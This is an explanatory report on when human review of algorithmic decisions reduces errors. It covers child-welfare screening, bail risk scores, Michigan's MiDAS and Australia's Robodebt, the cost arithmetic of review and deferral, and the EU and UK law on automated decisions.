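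The tool did influence decisions. Before its introduction, workers investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has staff for. But the share of investigations that led to a new offer of services rose from 18% to 21%.

The researchers think workers noticed errors partly because they could still open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Recruits who have always worked with a score might be easier to mislead, but the study could not test this.

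### Racial gaps in investigations

Hao-Fei Cheng and others reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers also reduced racial gaps. If the county had followed the tool alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. Under the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the finding as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding its erroneous decisions. But the narrower gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions, because they could have narrowed it by missing abused black children as well as by sparing families needless investigations.

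*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared decisions before and after the agency adopted the tool and found little change. The rate of investigation fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children. The two results are compatible because workers with the tool could have treated the groups about as evenly as they did before and still more evenly than the tool would have on its own.

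*Better Together?* (2025), another field experiment, found that giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

Overrides can also widen racial gaps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap in jailing grew after the scores were introduced, partly because of these overrides and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

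### Bail judges who overrode the score

The New York bail simulation did not show what judges would do if they had a model's advice and could reject it. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had that choice in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool, developed from local data, scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

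A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the tool had chosen which 85% to release. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it using outcomes under judges who released almost everyone. They could do this because judges received cases more or less at random within each shift.

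On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have missed court or been rearrested. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure for detained defendants could be quite different. Even so, the estimate suggests that judges often detained the wrong people.

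The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so luck alone doesn't explain the result. The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance.

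Angelova and colleagues tested whether the better judges had noticed something the tool missed. They built another model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were probably making good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, as the New York judges had.

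In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which were not especially predictive. These judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after handling a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they can't observe a judge's thinking in a particular case.

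Judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges don't seem to have sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, so a special concern with violence doesn't explain the weaker judges' performance either.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

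Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a different bail score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and of being arrested again. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received this information in a randomly chosen half of first hearings and decided the other half without it.

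*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when they saw the assessment. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without requiring money if they saw the score and 58% if they didn't. But 28% of all defendants were arrested for a new offence with the assessment and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

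Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations: the scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and requiring money seldom changed defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without paying but behave if they had to pay a small amount. If so, even a perfect risk score could have done little to improve the results.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of risk scores in general. A score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but an official also needs to know whether intervening would help. Some defendants would behave well with or without cash bail, some would offend either way, and for some, bail would make things worse. A reviewer who checks only the score's accuracy may never consider whether bail would help.

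In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County to compare decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. They counted it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or to release without cash bail someone who then misbehaved.

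Nobody can count all the mistakes of the first kind, but random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups. Suppose each has 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, the judge releases 640 people who behave well and 110 who don't. With it, she releases 650 who behave well and 100 who don't. Since the groups are alike on average, the assessment has led her to require bail from 10 fewer people who would have behaved well and 10 more who would have misbehaved. In the real data, the researchers found no significant difference in either kind of mistake.

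The judge disagreed with the assessment in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. In most of these disagreements, the assessment was harsher. Following it automatically would have led to more needless cash bail, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the assessment alone did worse than the judge. They also gave Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, the same facts about each defendant. It was also harsher and less accurate than the judge, though this is weak evidence about newer models.

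This result and the finding that a tool beats 90% of judges can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant, so they compare how well judges and the tool identify risky defendants. In Wisconsin, the assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without the assessment, required bail in 25%. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, so on that measure almost anyone who requires bail less often will make fewer mistakes. The judge could have done better than the assessment by being more lenient, even without being better at ranking defendants by risk.

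The result also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues clearly prefer the judge to the assessment only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release followed by a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent arrest. The researchers could not show that the judge was overriding the right recommendations.

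Human judgment can make a system harsher. In a similar trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, judges were usually harsher than the assessment. Imai and colleagues report that in 53% of the cases decided without the assessment, judges imposed cash bail even though the assessment would have recommended release. When judges saw the assessment, the figure was 46%.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), which reviews research on other courts, also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But advice can matter more in borderline cases, where *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge can expect from a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on a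 tool's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

### Fraud findings without staff in Michigan

In all these cases, a person still made the decision. Michigan's unemployment agency went further in October 2013, when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud, and the penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

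Until August 2015, MiDAS made many of these fraud findings with no staff involved. The agency later reviewed the findings from this period and reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the system had made alone and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have been overpaid by mistake.

The agency did not assign cases at random, so the comparison does not establish that staff halved the error rate. Staff may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, for example, and those replies could account for part of the difference.

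If staff did receive the same mix of cases, they must have caught a large share of the errors. Suppose they received 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were false. For only 44% of their fraud findings to be wrong, they could have upheld at most 118 false accusations, even if they upheld all 150 true ones. They would therefore have had to reject at least 732 of the 850 false accusations, or 86%. The published figures can't show whether they did, because accusations that staff rejected never became findings of fraud. Either way, 44% of the findings they did make were wrong, so their involvement was clearly not an adequate safeguard.

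### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax office records covered longer periods, often a full year. Before the scheme, an officer who noticed a discrepancy could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency told recipients to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't, the system spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

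Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims benefits. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13. The system spreads her A$26,000 income evenly over the year, which assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. It therefore records A$13,000 of undeclared income while she was on benefits, although she reported everything she earned. Payslips would show the error in minutes, but she may no longer have them.

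Removing the officers' checks let the agency increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. The next year it agreed to refund about A$720 million. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. Nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on their advice.

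Like Robodebt, MiDAS relied mainly on hand-written rules, so neither scheme can show how often a model fitted to data makes mistakes. Both schemes are also weaker evidence for reviewing every case than people often assume, because an agency can correct a faulty rule once for everyone.

In both schemes, the agency treated a discrepancy as proof unless the accused person could explain it, and stopped collecting the evidence that would have cleared many people. The same can happen after any system flags someone. An agency that used Ruth's risk score this way would repeat the mistake, even if the model found fraud better than random selection.

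### Information the machine lacked

The most useful overrides seem to have come from people who had information the machine lacked. Allegheny's call workers could see the correct records, and the better bail judges apparently drew on facts that the tool had not used. In Australia, payslips would have shown when a person had earned their income. None of these officials had to combine the same facts better than a machine, which is the task participants in experiments usually get.

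But more information is not enough. The weaker bail judges received the same kind of reports as the better ones, and their use of the extra facts made their decisions worse. Requiring officials to name a fact the model lacks before overriding it would not have prevented this, because the judges could have named an out-of-state address. The agency would also have to check whether the fact predicts anything.

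The city also couldn't easily have reserved overrides for its best judges. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, but their estimates were still generally too imprecise to determine reliably how well a particular judge performed. A benefits agency whose officials each override a few dozen flags a year would have even less evidence about which officials to trust.

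## When does human review reduce errors enough to justify its cost?

An agency can estimate how often, on average, its officials correct a machine's errors, how often they change a correct decision to a wrong one, and what their time costs, even if it doesn't know which officials are good at overriding the machine. If it can also put a price on a mistake, it can work out whether review is worth paying for.

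### The cost rule

Suppose a machine decides every case and an official then reviews the decision.

- e is the share of cases the machine gets wrong.
- c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer spoils.
- L is the cost of a wrong decision.
- k is the cost of a review, including what the delay costs the person waiting.

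The reviewer corrects the machine in a share ec of all cases and spoils its decision in a share (1 − e)f, so review pays when:

L[ec − (1 − e)f] > k

Since k is positive, the part in brackets must be positive too, so c/f must exceed (1 − e)/e. This is the same test as for accuracy alone. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. A higher L can justify an expensive review, but it can't justify using a reviewer who fails this test, because it also raises the cost of the errors she adds.

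In this example, the machine decides 10,000 cases and makes 500 errors (e = 5%). Each review costs €20, and the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions she sees. The table shows the results if she corrects 60% or 20% of the errors she sees, and if the agency sends her only the 2,000 cases in which the machine's answer is least certain. Those cases contain 400 of the 500 errors.

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net change in errors | Cost of review | Cost per net error avoided |
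|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, c = 60% | 300 | 190 | −110 | €200,000 | €1,818 |
| All 10,000, c = 20% | 100 | 190 | +90 | €200,000 | None avoided |
| 2,000 least certain, c = 60% | 240 | 32 | −208 | €40,000 | €192 |
| The other 8,000, c = 60% | 60 | 158 | +98 | €160,000 | None avoided |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases costs a fifth as much as reviewing everything and removes almost twice as many errors. The machine is wrong in 1.25% of the other 8,000 cases, so even a good reviewer would introduce more errors there than they correct.

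The €192 figure assumes that the reviewer is as good at uncertain cases as at the rest, but cases that are hard for the machine may be hard for her too. If she corrected only 30% of the errors in the uncertain cases and wrongly changed 5% of the correct decisions, she would correct 120 errors and create 80, so each net error avoided would cost €1,000. The assumption is most plausible when she can obtain missing information, such as a payslip, and least plausible when nobody can know the answer yet, as with reoffending.

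Improving reviewers can reduce errors as much as improving the software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which software flags likely payment errors in an American food benefit and officials check the flags. The simulation assumes that the software flags 80% of detectable errors and that officials correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so officials correct 64% of detectable errors. If either rate falls to 60%, they correct 48%, and 17 jurisdictions meet the target for payment errors through these reviews alone. These rates are assumptions, so an agency would need to measure its own.

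### Unequal mistakes

The rule so far gives every mistake the same price. Let R be the cost of a wrongful refusal and G the cost of a wrongful grant. When an official reviews a refusal, correcting a mistake saves R, while spoiling a correct refusal costs G. If e is now the share of refusals that are wrong, reviewing refusals pays when:

ecR − (1 − e)fG > k

For grants, R and G swap places. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs €3,000, because the claimant may fall behind with the rent, and a wrongful grant costs €500. The machine is wrong in 5% of its refusals and 5% of its grants. The reviewer is the weak one from the table, who corrects 20% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions.

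In 1,000 refusals, the reviewer corrects 10 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly pays 19 people. The number of mistakes rises by nine, but she prevents €30,000 of harm and causes €9,500. Since the reviews cost €20,000, the agency gains €500 overall. In 1,000 grants, she stops 10 wrongful payments, which saves €5,000, and wrongly refuses 19 people, which costs €57,000. This is one argument for reviewing only refusals.

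Reviewing refusals would no longer pay if a wrongful refusal cost €2,900 instead of €3,000. The comparison between the Wisconsin judge and the bail assessment was also sensitive to the relative weight of the two mistakes.

### Chow's reject rule

An agency that sends only some cases to an official needs a rule for choosing them. Researchers say that a model that can decline to answer has a "reject option." *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by the computer scientist C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow set out the best possible rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

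Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and passing the case to a person costs a fixed amount d. If the most likely answer has probability q of being right, giving it costs 1 − q on average. The system should therefore answer when 1 − q is less than d, and otherwise pass the case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with d = 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and passes on everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. With two possible answers, passing a case on is worthwhile only if d is below 0.5, because tossing a coin would cost 0.5 on average.

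In practice, d includes both the cost of the review and the mistakes that remain after it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) separates the two in an equivalent version of the cost rule. If r is the chance that a reviewed case is still wrong, review is worthwhile when q is less than 1 − r − k/L. If r is 10% and a review costs 2% as much as an error, an official should review every case where the machine's answer is less than 88% likely to be right. The threshold varies between cases when the losses, review costs or reviewers differ.

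Because wrongly refusing a claim costs more than wrongly granting one, the system should need more certainty to refuse than to grant. Suppose sending a claim to an official costs €100, including the expected cost of the official's mistakes. With the error costs above, the system should grant a claim on its own if the chance that the claimant doesn't qualify is below 20%, but refuse on its own only if that chance is above about 97%.

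These thresholds work only if the scores are true probabilities. Ruth's score of 0.83 was not a true probability, because every flagged request in her example scored above 0.80 but only 6% were fraudulent. With d = 0.2, an agency that took the scores literally would refuse every flagged request without review, and 94% of those refusals would be wrong. If it used the true figure of 6%, it would expect to lose £24 by paying a flagged £400 advance without a check. Even a perfect reviewer would be worth less than £24 per case, unless the checks also deterred fraud.

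In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) advise against Chow's rule when a model's probabilities are only estimates, as they usually are. They prefer to set the threshold from the model's measured true and false positive rates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) instead proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

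### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends on how likely the machine is to be wrong, but not on whether the particular official would do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that accounts for both. Their system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. If all errors are equally serious and asking the expert is free, the case should go to the expert whenever she is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. An agency can also include the cost of her time in the calculation.

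Suppose the machine's answer to a claim is 70% likely to be right, but officials get only 60% of such claims right. Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would send this claim to an official, who would probably do worse. If the machine's answer to another claim is 90% likely to be right, the rule would leave that claim to the machine, even though officials get 97% of such claims right because they can ask for a payslip.

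A simple way to apply this idea is to train a classifier to predict the answer and a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier wastes some of its capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway. They train the classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

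Both methods were tested on photographs of everyday objects and animals, with an expert simulated from online workers' answers. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. Comparing confidence gave 95.1%, so adding the machine did not improve accuracy. Training the two parts together gave 96.3%, and the machine handled about half of the photographs on its own.

A benefits agency would find this harder. To learn where officials do better than the machine, it needs cases for which it knows both the official's decision and the right answer. It rarely knows the right answer for people it refused or for open questions such as whether Daniel had "good cause". *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how the method has been extended to several experts, but an agency would then need enough of these cases for each official.

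### Errors that never reach a reviewer

In the 10,000-case example, 100 errors are in cases that no official sees. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline a case. In ambiguity rejection, the available facts don't settle the answer, for example because similar past cases ended in different ways. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common models can detect only ambiguity, so they may give an unfamiliar case a confident answer.

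Daniel's late claim scored 0.12. With d = 0.2, the system would refuse it without review. A check for novelty might not help him either, because the unusual part of his claim was in his letter, and in the data he was one of 500 people with the code "other".

British government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much the choice of outputs to review depends on how an agency sets up its system. Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, to sort 1,200 questions from members of parliament to the prime minister into 21 policy topics. Public bodies use AI for similar work, such as finding themes in consultation responses.

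Yorke compared eight set-ups of the same model, which differed, for example, in whether the instructions included worked examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. Their accuracy, measured against topics assigned by human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. When she flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the set-ups.

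In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers for review. Of the remaining answers, 83.6% were correct, compared with 69.6% of all answers, but a reviewer would not see about 126 of the roughly 365 errors. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and about 98% of the errors would not have been reviewed.

Part of this difference may come from how Yorke measured the score. She took it from a single point in the model's output, which may come before the final answer if the model reasons before answering. The score may then have little to do with the answer it is supposed to rate. But an agency could make the same mistake and wouldn't notice it from the accuracy figures. Yorke's reviews were also hypothetical, so her results show which errors reviewers would see, but not how many they would correct.

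Reviewers who checked only the questions on which the eight set-ups disagreed would miss more than half of the default set-up's errors, because on 191 questions all eight gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Some of the default set-up's errors may not be real errors, because a question can fit two topics. For example, the coders put a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under crime, while three of the set-ups put it under social welfare.

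The cost of review can also differ between similarly accurate systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At €20 a review, the difference would be €19,200 per 10,000 cases.

### Unequal access to review

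Using one threshold for everyone assumes that a given score means the same thing for every group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. As the models left more of the uncertain cases undecided, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five. But the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others, and in one dataset its accuracy fell.

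In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, letting a model decline half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. Chest X-rays show how one group can benefit less than another. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

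A reviewer who is equally accurate across groups doesn't necessarily reduce a model's bias against one of them. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a system for flagging hateful or offensive tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other tweets. A simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds had a gap of only 3 points. When the system chose between the classifier and this expert by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. With a different expert, who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English, the gap was 15.1 points. An agency therefore has to test the whole system, because it can't predict the result from separate tests of the model and the reviewers.

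Routing by confidence may also break the law. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits a rule that applies to everyone but puts a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues apply this test to a system in which officials make every decision but see the model's prediction only when it is fairly certain. If this disadvantaged a group whose predictions were less certain, the agency would have to justify the rule and explain why it didn't, for example, recalibrate the model or set different thresholds for different groups.

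Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show officials every prediction and attach a warning to uncertain ones. They accept that this may not improve decisions, since an official might treat the warning as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. Public bodies must also look for such problems. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was.

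If the machine decides the confident cases alone, it is less clear which group is worse off. People with uncertain scores wait longer, but an official considers their cases. People whom the machine confidently but wrongly refuses get a quick decision and no review. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all groups. That training requires knowing the group of each person in the training data, which an agency may not know.

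### Harms without a price

An agency that can't agree on a value for L can still calculate the cost of each error avoided and ask whether sparing one person a wrongful refusal is worth €192, or €1,818. This is easier than putting a price on a lost home in advance, but it still treats all wrongful refusals as equal, even though a delay that one claimant can cover from savings may leave another without food.

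The calculation also offsets one person's loss with another's gain. In the first row of the table, review avoids 110 errors overall, but officials changed correct decisions to wrong ones for 190 people. If some of those people were wrongly refused, the overall improvement would not answer their complaint.

The rule also omits what an agency may owe people besides accuracy, such as having someone accountable for a refusal. An agency could add the value of a hearing to the benefits of review, but any figure would be arbitrary, and a large enough one would justify any review.

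## Which decisions do data protection law and the EU AI Act reserve for a person?

Under European data protection law, whether a machine may decide alone depends mainly on how strongly the decision affects the person concerned. The law does not require agencies to quantify the harm from errors. The EU's newer AI Act mainly aims to ensure that people can oversee risky systems, and only a few of its rules require a person to make or confirm a decision.

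### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect in May 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Refusing a benefit has a legal effect because it changes what the person is entitled to. The preamble's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

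The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) tells organisations to consider the effect on a person's money, work, health, education, housing and access to essential services. The same decision may affect some people much more than others, and an organisation that can't reliably identify those people should protect everyone. A short delay in paying an advance might therefore count as significant if some applicants need the money for rent that day.

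The test depends on the decision's effect, regardless of how often the machine is wrong or how much judgment the decision takes. For example, calculating someone's tax bill has a legal effect even if the arithmetic is perfect.

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision when it is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Public bodies mostly need the last of these, because a benefit claim is not a contract and someone who needs rent money is hardly free to refuse consent. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law might authorise such decisions.

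The article expressly gives people a right to human intervention only when the decision relies on a contract or consent. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that a law authorising automated decisions must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

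Under Article 22, an agency can't hand most public decisions to a machine on its own initiative. A legislature can authorise this, as long as the person affected can still reach a human afterwards. The CJEU also treats the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a regulator can act against an agency even if no one has complained.

### When a score counts as the decision

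*OQ v Land Hessen* made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by calling a machine's output advice. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

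The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the banks gave the score a determining role. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the CJEU had ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

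The same reasoning could apply to a national fraud office that scores claimants for local councils. It is less clear how far it extends to an agency that produces its own scores, since that agency can explain both the score and the decision. Even in such an agency, having an official approve every output may not be enough, because guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, quoted by Rijo, require more than "a token review".

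A court applying the SCHUFA test to Ruth's agency would look at what officials do after the model flags a request. In her example, the model flagged 300 requests, of which 18 were fraudulent. The flag would determine who was refused if officials refused 290 of those requests, but not if they refused about 20 and paid the rest. The CJEU did not ask whether the banks were right to trust SCHUFA's scores, so an agency probably couldn't defend automatic reliance on its model by showing that the model was accurate.

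In a later case, from 2025, the CJEU ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. According to Rijo, an organisation that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

### Air passengers

The strictest requirement for human review in EU law covers a much narrower group of decisions. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national authorities, which screen it for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The authorities check passengers against databases and "pre-determined criteria", which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as abstract profiles drawn from past and current investigations. The profiles are meant to find suspects the police don't yet know about.

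The EU Passenger Name Record Directive requires a person to review every match individually by "non-automated means" (European Law Blog, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*). Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme, and in June 2022 the CJEU limited the authorities' powers to what is strictly necessary (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

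*A Directive altered beyond recognition* gives two reasons why the ruling also restricted machine learning. First, the criteria must be set in advance, so authorities may not use a self-learning system that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Second, because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program picked someone, and that person could then not challenge the match effectively in court.

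Lawyers disagree about how much this rules out. A Verfassungsblog post calls the passage ambiguous and infers that authorities may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. The first objection may not apply to a model that analysts fit once, test and change only after a person approves a new version, because the model cannot modify itself. The second objection still applies if the model consists of hundreds of decision trees, because preventing changes doesn't make it easier to explain. A short list of criteria written by hand would meet both objections.

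The CJEU also told member states to set clear and precise rules for the human reviews, so a legislature can't satisfy the directive just by having an official check matches before they go to the police. But the duty to review covers only matches, so the reviews can't find a terrorist the system missed.

The judgment interprets one directive, under which the state screens huge numbers of travellers who have done nothing suspicious. Applying its limits on machine learning to benefit fraud would mean arguing by analogy, though benefit agencies also screen many honest people to find a few offenders.

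### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published that October, says the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. The regulator found that the deactivation became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

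The regulator found no human reviewers in the case that led to the fine. The CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore gives little guidance on how much review would have been enough, although the fine is sometimes read as a warning about reviewers who approve whatever a computer recommends.

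Uber disputes some of the facts and has appealed. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, drew on the decision and Uber's response. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and drivers could dispute them. It also says that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021.

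If the decision survives the appeal, it will matter for public bodies because the regulator treated even a temporary suspension as a significant decision, and still considered it automated when the driver could complain later. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that such decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

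An agency that holds back a payment as soon as a model flags the claim does something similar, even if an official later decides whether to pay. A one-day wait is much less serious than losing a job, and a legislature can authorise such holds, an option Uber did not have. But in a close parallel, the ICO says that an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision.

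The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 addresses token reviewers. According to PPC Land, it would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original article as the law.

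### The British reform

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* largely reversed the rule by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Human review therefore comes after the decision, and the person usually has to ask for it.

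Sensitive data remains restricted. A significant decision based even partly on data about, say, health or ethnicity may not be solely automated unless one of two conditions is met:

- The decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

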